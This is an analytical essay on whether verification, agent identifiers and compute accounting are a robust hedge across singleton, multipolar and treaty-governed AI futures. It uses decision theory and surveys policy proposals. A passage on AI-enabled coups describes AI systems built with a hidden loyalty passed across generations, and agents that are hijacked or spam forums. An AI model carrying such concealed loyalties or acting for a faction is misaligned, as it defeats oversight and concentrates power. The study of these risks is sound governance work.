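# Verification, Agent Identity and Compute Accounting as a Hedge Across AI Futures

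## Three futures, three kinds of tool, and what makes a policy robust

Verification, agent identity and compute accounting are three kinds of tool for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Verification means checking that a party follows agreed rules, using evidence that does not require trusting that party. Agent identity is a checkable identifier that links an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) to the party accountable for it. Compute accounting means keeping checkable records of where AI chips are, how much computing they do and for what purpose. Some writers on AI policy recommend building all three now because they expect the tools to be useful whether one power comes to dominate the world, many powers go on competing, or governments agree on common rules. If they are right, nobody needs to predict which future will happen before starting work.

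That last step is attractive because predictions of how AI will affect the balance of power differ widely, and a policy that helped in every case would let people agree on what to do even if they disagree about the future. Whether these tools amount to such a policy depends partly on what they can do and partly on what "robust" means, which decision theory defines fairly precisely.

### The three futures

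In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is much broader than world government, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise stays out of sight.

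A singleton may be good, bad or neutral. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that leaves every participant poorer. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state ruins its economy today, some of its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform. Under a bad singleton, there are no other countries to take in emigrants, compete or set a better example.

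In a *multipolar world*, several powers exist and none can impose its will on the rest. Under *coordinated governance*, separate powers remain but follow shared, enforced rules on AI. If the leading AI states agreed to cap the size of the systems they train and punished breaches, that would count, even if they stayed rivals in everything else.

Coordinated governance and a singleton can overlap. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents accept the code and monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, the holdouts do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though no one is in charge. A strong enough treaty regime on AI could meet that description.

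One workable way to separate coordinated governance from a singleton is by whether members can leave. Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A regime lacks that power if a large state can still quit and build a rival AI programme, even with severe consequences for itself, so this is still coordinated governance. Once no member can do so, the regime is a singleton, regardless of how it is described in its founding documents. Some such line is necessary because the decision rules discussed below assume that the futures do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

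### Why long-run selection matters

These futures differ in who holds power, and over a long enough period they may also differ in what kinds of agent exist. *Selection* here means the process by which the agents that spread and gain resources fastest become most of the population. The worry is that these agents may have little in them that anyone now values.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) builds the argument on minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom mainly has in mind uploads, human brains scanned and run as software, but notes that artificial intelligences could also reproduce almost instantly. If such minds copied themselves freely, their population could double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence, where small differences in efficiency decide who multiplies. Some agents, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic, would spend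 part of their resources on humour, art, friendship and other things worth having for their own sake. Others might work without pause, or hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules until nothing conscious remained. If these others turn out to be more efficient, the eudaemonic agents either die out or survive with a steadily shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to something else.

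Bostrom considers two remedies. A society could try to stop such agents from arising, but he thinks this is hopeless as a main strategy, because growth, learning and the recombination of modules can all produce them unexpectedly, and some people alive today would choose that path. It could instead change what it rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A single country that taxes its most efficient agents makes itself less productive than its rivals, and selection then acts on countries instead of individuals. Countries that foresee this may drop the policy before anyone overtakes them. A singleton has no rivals, so it can keep the tax. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this sense, though he would count a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

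*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Hanson (1998), reaches a similar conclusion from a model of interstellar colonisation. Colonists land at a habitable spot, grow, and send out more ships. Nobody enforces property rights over unsettled places, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Colonists want different things and are free to pursue them. Let *x* be the distance of each hop, *T* the time from one landing to the next, and *G* the number of ships that each colony can expect to deliver safely to the next stop. At the leading edge, the surviving strategy maximises average speed *x/T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* stayed above 1 there, some colonists could give up a little growth for a little speed and pull ahead, becoming the new leading edge. In the long run, the colonists at the edge are therefore those who care chiefly about staying there. Hanson compares the result to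 a wildfire that burns through the easy kindling and moves on.

In Hanson's model, greed, or something that looks like it, emerges among the colonists because everyone else has fallen behind, not because Hanson assumes it. Hanson (2008) later argued that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. If that is right, the choice between a multipolar world, coordinated governance and a singleton could still matter long after those institutions are gone.

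Both arguments are conditional, as Bostrom and Hanson acknowledge. Bostrom writes that we do not know whether the bad outcome is the default. He also describes a way to avoid it that needs no singleton at the start. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and in a general conflict some eudaemonic agents could bargain their way into the winning side and be safe from then on. Hanson says his model leaves aside property rights and other coordination among colonies, as well as slower waves of colonists who want different things. A change in one engineering assumption may also matter. In *Space races*, a reply to Hanson that uses a different colonisation model, settlers travel long distances in few generations, which gives selection fewer rounds in which to act and might lead to different strategies.

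Forecasts of the world order are no more certain. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, citing the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also thought that better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. Nobody has a settled method for weighing these forces against each other.

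### Choosing without a forecast

The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this sort of situation deep uncertainty. Analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model of how things work is right, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI policy meets all three conditions, since people disagree about whether competition selects for bad agents, how likely a singleton is, and whether a singleton would be a rescue or a catastrophe.

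Under these conditions, a policy tuned to the best guess may do badly as soon as the guess is wrong. Lempert and colleagues describe how the American Press Association asked 74 commentators in 1893 what life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to make a long working day. Some of the commentators did rather well, but in 1893 no one could have known which. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on prediction in such conditions can undermine public trust as well as the decision itself. The RAND team recommends asking which actions today fit our long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. People propose the three kinds of tool in that spirit.

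### The three kinds of tool

The familiar model for verification is arms inspection. Two states agree to limit their missiles, each declares how many it has, and each sends inspectors to the other's bases to check the declaration. The states do not need to trust each other, as long as each believes that a hidden missile has a real chance of being found. An AI agreement might ban training systems above a certain size, or require a data centre to run only approved work. Inspectors would then need evidence that the data centre's owner cannot easily forge, and the owner would want to provide it without revealing trade or military secrets.

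Agent identity resembles a vehicle registration plate. A bystander can report the plate number, and the police can use a register to find the vehicle's keeper, but the plate doesn't reveal the driver's character or prevent a crash. An identifier for an AI agent, or for one running copy of it, would work the same way when the agent places an order, sends a message or breaks into a computer. Attribution, which means establishing which agent performed an action and on whose behalf, also requires an accurate register and somebody to record the identifier when the agent acts. Thieves put false plates on cars, and an agent's operator may have similar reasons to strip or copy an identifier.

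Compute accounting is closest to a bank audit, in which an auditor checks the bank's ledger against outside evidence, such as statements from customers and counterparties, and looks for sums that don't match. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). An account of compute might start with sales records that show who bought which chips, then add checks that the chips are still where the buyer installed them and logs of the work they have done. If a large cluster were missing from the account, the auditor would have reason to investigate.

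The tools overlap in use. A treaty that caps training runs is hard to verify unless someone counts compute, and a rule about what agents may do means little if no one can tell whose agent broke it. The tools also share an economic logic that Bostrom noticed when discussing how advanced minds might prove their qualities to each other. Direct inspection by a trusted auditor produces a signal that is hard to fake but easy to send when it is true. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and expensive watches. A state with nothing to hide would want roughly this kind of signal from an AI inspection, provided the auditor deserves the trust.

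### Dominance, regret and option value

The simplest way to choose a policy without relying on forecasts is *dominance*. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible future and better in some. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) introduces the reasoning with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted, but that it settles a real decision all too seldom. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* states the rule as a prohibition on choosing a dominated strategy.

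Dominance is especially appealing here because it needs no probabilities. It can even settle choices where the usual method, averaging the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a coin-tossing game whose payoffs swing between ever larger gains and losses, so that it has no average value. A second game with the same payoffs plus a dollar is better however the coin falls, even though averages cannot rank the two.

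Most policies are better in some futures and worse in others, and then something has to measure how badly each can miss. *Regret* is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best available option would have yielded there. Lempert and colleagues write it, for a strategy *j* in a future *f*, as

regret(*j*, *f*) = max over all strategies *j′* of performance(*j′*, *f*) − performance(*j*, *f*).

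How well a policy performs depends on the values used to judge it, so people with different values may compute different regrets for the same policy. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage preferred the term "loss" because he found "regret" charged with emotion.

He had a good reason for measuring the gap and not just the worst outcome. Suppose a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it costs him 1 unit whether or not it is sound. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. If he considers only the worst outcomes, he will replace the ladder whatever a fallible test indicates, because relying on the test leaves some chance of injury. Minimizing the largest regret gives a more sensible answer. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one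 has a regret of 9. If a free test errs one time in ten, following it has an expected regret of 0.9 when the ladder is defective and 0.2 when it is sound. Both are well below the regret of 2 he risks by replacing the ladder without testing it, so he should test it and act on the result.

The minimax rule also has faults, which Savage acknowledged. Offered an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, a follower of the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although the bet was plainly a poor one, because the rule ignores what people know about probabilities. Savage found it reasonable mainly where the largest possible loss under the chosen act is small and the alternatives risk much more. Lempert and colleagues add that a very unlikely catastrophe can determine the choice, and that a member of a group can manipulate the result by lying about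 how much weight they give a scenario. They use a looser standard, calling a strategy *robust* if it has small regret across a wide range of plausible futures and across the value systems of the different parties. A policy can be robust in this sense without dominating any alternative. The people who choose it should then know in which futures it does badly, because by choosing it they have treated those futures as less important.

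*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD traces one version of the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. They studied uncertain, irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on a wilderness, where waiting brings new information. Suppose a project cannot be undone and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or −8. Committing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting until the answer is known, and going ahead only if it is good, is worth 5 on average. The option value is the difference of 4, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

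Spending money early on the three kinds of tool gives a government the option to use them later. A government that decides in some future crisis that it wants an agreement on AI cannot have a verified one unless someone has already developed the means of inspection, which may take years. Lempert and colleagues find that robust strategies are usually adaptive in this way, beginning with modest steps and specifying what new information would change the course. They also warn that decision-makers can feign adaptivity to put off hard choices. Option value can also be a reason not to build a tool, since one that is hard to remove once installed limits later choices.

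### The argument in a table

At its strongest, the claim that the tools pay off in any future is a claim of dominance. The payoffs below are made up. They are net of the cost of building, and higher is better.

| | Singleton | Multipolar world | Coordinated governance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the tools | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Do not build them | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Regret of building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of not building | 1 | 1 | 2 |

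Building yields 1 with a singleton, 6 in a multipolar world and 10 under coordinated governance, while not building yields 0, 5 and 8. Building does better in all three futures, so it dominates and its regret is always zero. The largest regret of not building is 2.

Building is still the better choice when we put probabilities back in. If *p* is the probability of coordinated governance, the average advantage of building is 1 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 1 + *p*. That advantage is 1 for someone certain of a singleton and 2 for someone certain of a treaty, so both would choose to build. The low figures in the singleton column don't affect this result. A reader who expects a benevolent singleton could add 20 to both, and the difference between them would stay the same.

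The numbers only illustrate the form of the argument, and nobody has measured anything like them. The conclusion depends on three assumptions: building has the better result in every column, there are only two choices, and the choice does not affect which future arrives. Savage's businessman could take the third assumption for granted, because buying a property does not affect who wins a presidential election, but tools for monitoring and control might help decide who ends up in charge.

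## The case for building the tools now

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI, usually by agreement among developers or states. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Some of the most detailed proposals for verification and compute accounting respond to that request.

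The signatories reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need extra time to improve security and oversight. But every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026), and both companies had endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The letter is only a few paragraphs long, and the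 signatories did not name particular tools or give evidence that pacing would work.

### Preparing without a forecast

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a detailed answer nine days later. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) finds good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence on how far this will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. Their companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, adds that they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for steps a government could take before settling either question.

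IFP sets five criteria for such steps:

- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They do not set up a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse.

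The criterion about cost is what makes a recommendation "low-regret". If the danger never appears, the government has lost little by preparing for it.

Six of the 23 recommendations concern verification. IFP reasons that a country that agrees to limit its AI research gains an advantage by secretly continuing it. A government can threaten domestic offenders with legal action, but a reliable agreement between countries today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Better tools would let governments restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone. IFP warns that without such tools, "pacing" AI research could in practice mean pausing it.

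On an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and none of the technologies is mature. IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. The consortium would provide shared test hardware, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can check. In the most ambitious competition, each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

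The list also covers compute accounting. The US export-control agency would keep a registry of AI chips, using information that chipmakers hold about their customers. Intelligence agencies would track where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and what they do with it. Two further recommendations, grouped under "option value", are for the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and shared guidelines on risk, and for countries with national AI institutes to do similar work together. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic and signed the employees' letter, welcomed the list because it would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

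A policy that is low-regret for one country may not be for another, however. The list also includes tighter controls on the export of chips and chipmaking equipment, which IFP supports partly because they would extend the American lead over China. A Chinese official would not call those controls low-regret. Lempert and colleagues require a robust strategy to do tolerably well by the values of the different parties, as well as across futures. Verification research has a better chance of meeting that standard, since both governments could use the results. IFP concedes that other countries may trust the tools less if the US government helps to build them, but it accepts that risk because it thinks speed matters more.

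In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue more broadly that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, while spending "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on the capacity to regulate it well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that institutions capable of providing it take years to build.

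They oppose detailed early rules because such rules go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Skilled staff and good information, by contrast, remain useful when the technology changes.

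Winter and Bullock also come closest to arguing that preparation is useful under different world orders. They consider Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects the US government to take over AI development in a crash programme, and Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer who wants to avoid such a centralised project. If Aschenbrenner is right, a prepared government will run the programme better. If people prefer Buterin's open alternative, a prepared government is less likely to seize control in a panic. Aschenbrenner's path could lead towards a singleton and Buterin's towards a multipolar world.

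However, the capacity they have in mind consists of reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better security and expert staff. They do not discuss verification hardware or agent identifiers, so their argument supports those tools only by analogy. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes that analogy when it calls for many competing designs in the spirit of "radical optionality". Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest. The paper also notes that some verification tools can check several rules, while others can check only one. A single-purpose tool has less option value, because a government has to guess years ahead which rule it will want to enforce.

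### Uses that do not depend on a treaty

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) treats verification as general infrastructure, with uses in ordinary commerce as well as arms control. On this view, money spent on verification would not be wasted if there were no international agreement.

Verification tools could let customers confirm which AI model they are dealing with and be more confident that the provider is not copying their data. Companies could give outside auditors much deeper access to their systems without exposing trade secrets. Auditors can now usually only question a model and read its answers. Regulators could get evidence that a model's training data contains no dangerous knowledge. Countries that buy AI services from abroad could demand proof that the service cannot retain their data, and rival states could show each other that their civilian data centres are not doing military work.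 Harack adds that one set of tools could demonstrate compliance with company standards, national law and international agreements, so a company would not have to pay for a separate system for each.

Some of this is already possible. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without seeing the data. Harack thinks the same approach could work at scale today. He expects people to have strong incentives to build the rest because the tools are useful.

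IFP is less confident about those incentives. It says most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes and are too far from market for industry to develop alone, and that much of the work has no clear commercial potential. The two views are easier to reconcile because the security needed depends on who might try to cheat. Harack relies for now on confidential computing, hardware that runs a computation without letting outsiders, including the machine's owner, see the data. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Businesses may well pay for the commercial version, but governments or philanthropists will probably have to fund the much stronger one that a treaty between great powers needs.

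*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) gives a different reason for wanting verification in a competitive world, because safety research can fail to make anyone safer. Suppose a company spends six months testing each model, and someone invents a method that gives the same assurance in three. The company could keep testing for six months and release a safer model. If it fears that a rival will release first, it may instead test for three months and release a model sooner that is no safer than before. Trager argues that verification could prevent this, because each competitor could maintain its standards if it knew the others were doing the same.

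He distinguishes two forms of verification and says both are needed. In "home system" verification, the checker controls the system, and companies that rent out computing power can act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do in finance. In "remote system" verification, another party controls the system and has to convince the checker that the system has the right properties. Domestic rules can draw largely on the first form, but agreements between rival states need the second, which has all the technical problems of the first plus the problem of trust.

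### Agents that deal with strangers

People and businesses will increasingly deal with AI agents that belong to strangers, and without a way to identify those agents, they may not know whom to contact when something goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as one user's chat session, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one.

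One of their examples is an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cut off the agent's access to its own service, but the agent can move to the next one. With a shared identifier, all the forums can report the same agent to the company running it, which can shut it down. In another example, an agent creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links between their identifiers back to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so here the identifiers might only save time.

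The paper expects demand for agent identifiers from several groups. Governments want to investigate fraud, online services want to keep out abusive agents, and businesses want to know whether they can trust an agent before sharing sensitive information with it. Any of these groups could refuse or restrict agents that lack an identifier. But the paper recommends only limited experimentation, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people, and says that agents without identifiers should still have access to services. It is cautious because identifiers would be a burden to put in place, could create privacy and security risks, and would have uncertain wider effects on society.

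Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. They compare training an agent to behave well with training a driver, and shared systems with the traffic lights and roundabouts that a road network also needs. Their proposals include ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents, undo an agent's mistakes and enforce commitments between agents. They expect people to deal with agents more readily if someone is answerable for them, as passengers are more willing to use ride-hailing apps that check drivers' identities.

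### The benefit claimed in each future

Three tools and three futures give nine possible benefits. The table marks a benefit as "argued" if an author cited above or a verification study discussed below makes the case for it, and as "inferred" if it is a reasonable extension of their claims.

| | Singleton | Multipolar world | Coordinated governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks on its own officials and machines, and proof that it keeps promises to weaker parties (inferred) | Claims that companies, customers and rival states can check (argued) | Evidence that members are keeping to the rules (argued) |
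| Agent identity | A trail from an AI agent's action to the official who ordered it (inferred) | Trust and redress between strangers who use agents (argued) | Enforcement of shared rules on agents across borders (inferred) |
| Compute accounting | Detection of secret AI projects within the state (inferred) | Knowledge of rivals' capacity, and control over who buys chips (argued) | Detection of undeclared data centres and forbidden training runs (argued) |

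The benefits under **coordinated governance** are the easiest to see, because an agreement creates rules that someone has to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate compute and confirm that known compute is not carrying out a large training run and that model test results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to find undeclared data centres. Inspectors could compare suppliers' records with satellite and infrared images, follow up news reports of construction, and visit building sites to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. The first study assumes substantial political will for cooperation, so it describes what the tools could do for governments that already want an agreement.

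The case for agent identity is less developed here. Chan and colleagues suggest that future agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, as long as others did the same. That proposal needs enforceable commitments more than identifiers. But if states agreed on rules for agents, they would presumably need identifiers that work across borders to tell whose agent had broken them.

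In a **multipolar world**, the case for verification comes from Harack and Trager, and the case for identifiers comes from both papers on agents. For compute accounting, IFP recommends monitoring that does not require the other side's consent. Even if diplomacy failed completely, the United States could estimate how much compute a rival has and keep American chips away from buyers it does not trust. The benefit goes to the country doing the monitoring, and the country being monitored may see it as a loss. By contrast, both sides can gain when one of them voluntarily proves a claim.

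The **singleton** column is the weakest. None of these authors argues that a power without rivals would benefit from the tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closest. It makes proposals for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The proposals include an independent team to measure risk, a response plan for "internal power grabs" and a project to develop verification technology. But the verification technology is meant to check international agreements, and the response plans also cover AGI development by adversaries, so other powers still matter in the world the proposals describe.

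Still, there is a plausible case. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A court would then need to know that a ministry was running the approved system and not an altered copy. Amodo lists proving that a particular computer is running a particular model as an example use of its technology. Identifiers could link an agent's action to the official who ordered it, which would make it harder to blame the machine. Compute accounting could reveal that a government faction had diverted chips to train its own AI.

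Proof of promises is a harder case. A singleton might promise a formerly independent country that it will not use AI to monitor its citizens' private messages. Verification might let the country detect a breach, but it would have no army or ally to defend it. The proof is valuable only if a court, a legislature or some other body within the singleton can act on it, or if the rulers care about being believed. A democratic world republic might meet either condition, but a dictatorship probably would not. A power that is still rising may have a better reason to offer proof, since its rivals could otherwise try to stop it.

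The claim of dominance has to hold in every column. Five of the nine benefits have support from an author, but none of those five is in the singleton column. The earlier table's made-up payoff of 1 against 0 for a singleton therefore rests on inference, and it depends on what kind of singleton forms.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Advocates of building the tools now often combine three claims into one argument: that the tools help in every future, that they cost little if nobody uses them, and that work must start early because it takes years. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a tool might be valuable in every future but quick to build, in which case governments could wait until they needed it.

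Together, the published arguments make a good case that the tools would help in many futures, but they don't establish that the tools would help in every future. When IFP calls a measure low-regret, it mainly considers futures that differ in whether automated AI research turns out to be fast and dangerous, not in who ends up governing the world. Harack identifies many beneficiaries, but mostly in a world where companies and states compete or strike agreements. Winter and Bullock consider a wider range of political outcomes, but for a different set of policies.

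**The tools cost little if unused.** This argument is most convincing for research. According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Winter and Bullock argue that such sums are worth spending even if there is a 95% chance the money is wasted. At those odds, the benefit of success must exceed 20 times the cost, so a $50 million cluster would need a 5% chance of preventing more than $1 billion of harm. That is a low threshold if AI is as consequential as they suppose.

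The cost of installing verification tools throughout the industry is still uncertain. IFP wants a pilot data centre partly to find out whether a complete system can run at an acceptable cost, and it says one family of cryptographic proofs is still far too slow for everyday use. A government can leave a prototype power meter in a laboratory until it needs one, but Chan and colleagues point out that agent identifiers work only if other parties recognise them. A society that wants identifiers ready for an emergency therefore has to put them into use beforehand and accept the loss of privacy from the start.

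Whether work must start early depends on how long the tools take to build and how much warning there will be. If a tool takes three years to build and the need becomes clear only one year ahead, a government that waits for that warning will go two years without a tool it needs. With four years' warning, it could wait and still have the tool in time. Harack thinks a robust verification system will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, and IFP expects that AI progress could accelerate with little warning. If both are right, a government that waits may not have the tools in time.

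Some tools are more urgent than others. In early 2025, when agents still struggled with websites designed for people, Chan and colleagues saw a chance to steer agents into separate channels where services could require identifiers. They called this work time-sensitive because agents would have less reason to use such channels once they could manage ordinary websites. They thought systems for more distant capabilities, such as complex agreements between agents, could wait.

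Verification tools may arrive too late even if work on them starts early. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If serious work on verification began in April 2026, when Harack wrote, and took three years, a robust system would be ready about a year after OpenAI's target date. IFP recognises that governments may want an agreement before the verification technology exists, and says that intelligence agencies would then probably have to do much of the checking.

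## The cases against: concentrated power, poor timing and better alternatives

Critics doubt these tools for different reasons. Some fear that a system for watching and stopping computation would help one group take control of everyone else. Others expect governments to need verification, but think the elaborate versions can wait until a crisis brings money and staff. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather prepare society to absorb harm from AI, because they doubt that anyone can restrict the technology to a few groups for long.

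### Who else could use the tools

A system that lets a treaty body see every large cluster of AI chips and switch off any that breaks the rules would also work for a dictator, with no change to the engineering. If he captured that body, or built the same system at home, he too could see every cluster and switch off the ones his opponents were using.

Bostrom thought that better surveillance could help a singleton form and that cryptography could hinder a centralised one. He also thought that a singleton might last forever if its surveillance and security technology could stop every internal challenge. Verification lets inspectors check other people's computers, as surveillance does, but often relies on cryptography to hide what is on them. Compute accounting and agent identity look more like surveillance.

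If Bostrom is right, building the tools could change the odds of each future, and the made-up payoffs used earlier are no longer enough to decide whether to build them. In the singleton and multipolar worlds, building was worth 1 and 6, and not building was worth 0 and 5. If these are the only two futures and building also raises the probability of a singleton by *d*, its average advantage falls from 1 to 1 − 5*d*, and it becomes the worse choice once *d* exceeds 20 percentage points. If the singleton would instead be a tyranny, worth −100 with the tools and −101 without them, building still does better in each future taken alone. But its average advantage is then 1 − 106*d*, so raising the probability of a singleton by one percentage point makes building the worse choice.

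Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives reasons to think that a future tyrant would need less help than past ones. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways in which AI more capable than human experts could remove that check:

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
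- The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army was using systems that had it.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military robots. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

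Compute accounting most directly affects exclusive access. An official with a full register of chips and the authority to approve what runs on them could deny computing power to every rival project while exempting a favoured one. Agent identifiers might give the same official a list of the people whose agents were organising against him. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

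Laws could in principle limit the tools to their stated purpose. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists cases where democracies failed to do this with earlier kinds of surveillance. The US National Security Agency set up PRISM without Congress's knowledge to collect user data from large technology companies. Dutch officials used a secret model to score people's risk of welfare fraud, and members of parliament learned of it only after a leak. London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at protests, and courts reviewed this only months later.

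The paper gives several reasons for these failures. Overseers may not understand the technology, security agencies have exemptions from ordinary rules, and companies profit from selling governments more access. All three could apply to records of computing, because the records would be highly technical, they would be kept mainly for national security, and AI companies would hold much of the data.

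*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) explains why monitoring might spread beyond data centres, though supporters can answer that watching data centres is very different from watching citizens. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he favours giving the world the means to slow AI down. Better algorithms reduce the compute a project needs, and he cites an estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an illicit project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up after a little over two years of a pause. Governments that wanted a longer pause would have to look for forbidden research as well as forbidden data centres, and research leaves far fewer physical traces. Carlsmith already finds the monitoring of compute somewhat scary, and he calls the surveillance needed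 to be confident that nobody anywhere is doing secret research "extremely scary".

Carlsmith also describes how a treaty between equals could turn into something closer to a singleton. Within one country, a regulator can judge whether an AI system is safe without building one, much as aviation authorities certify planes made by others. Companies can show the regulator their methods and keep competing. Rival states have no such neutral regulator. If the United States had to justify its next system to an international body with Chinese staff, it would probably assume that its methods would reach Beijing at once. The members could share their methods openly, though the leading country would be hard to persuade. They could also stop approving new systems, or one coalition could become strong enough to decide for everyone. Carlsmith worries most about arrangements that merge AI development into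 a single project or depend on one country's military supremacy. He also worries that democracies might slow down and lose their lead to authoritarian states.

Supporters of the tools reply that unrestrained AI development also concentrates power, in companies and governments, and that a slowdown would give societies time to build checks. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and does not claim to know which effect is larger. He still thinks the case for "building the brakes" is strong, and suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among several bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. In the made-up example, the tools would also gain value if they made a treaty more likely. Every 10 percentage points of probability shifted from the multipolar world to coordinated governance would add 0.4 to the average value of building them.

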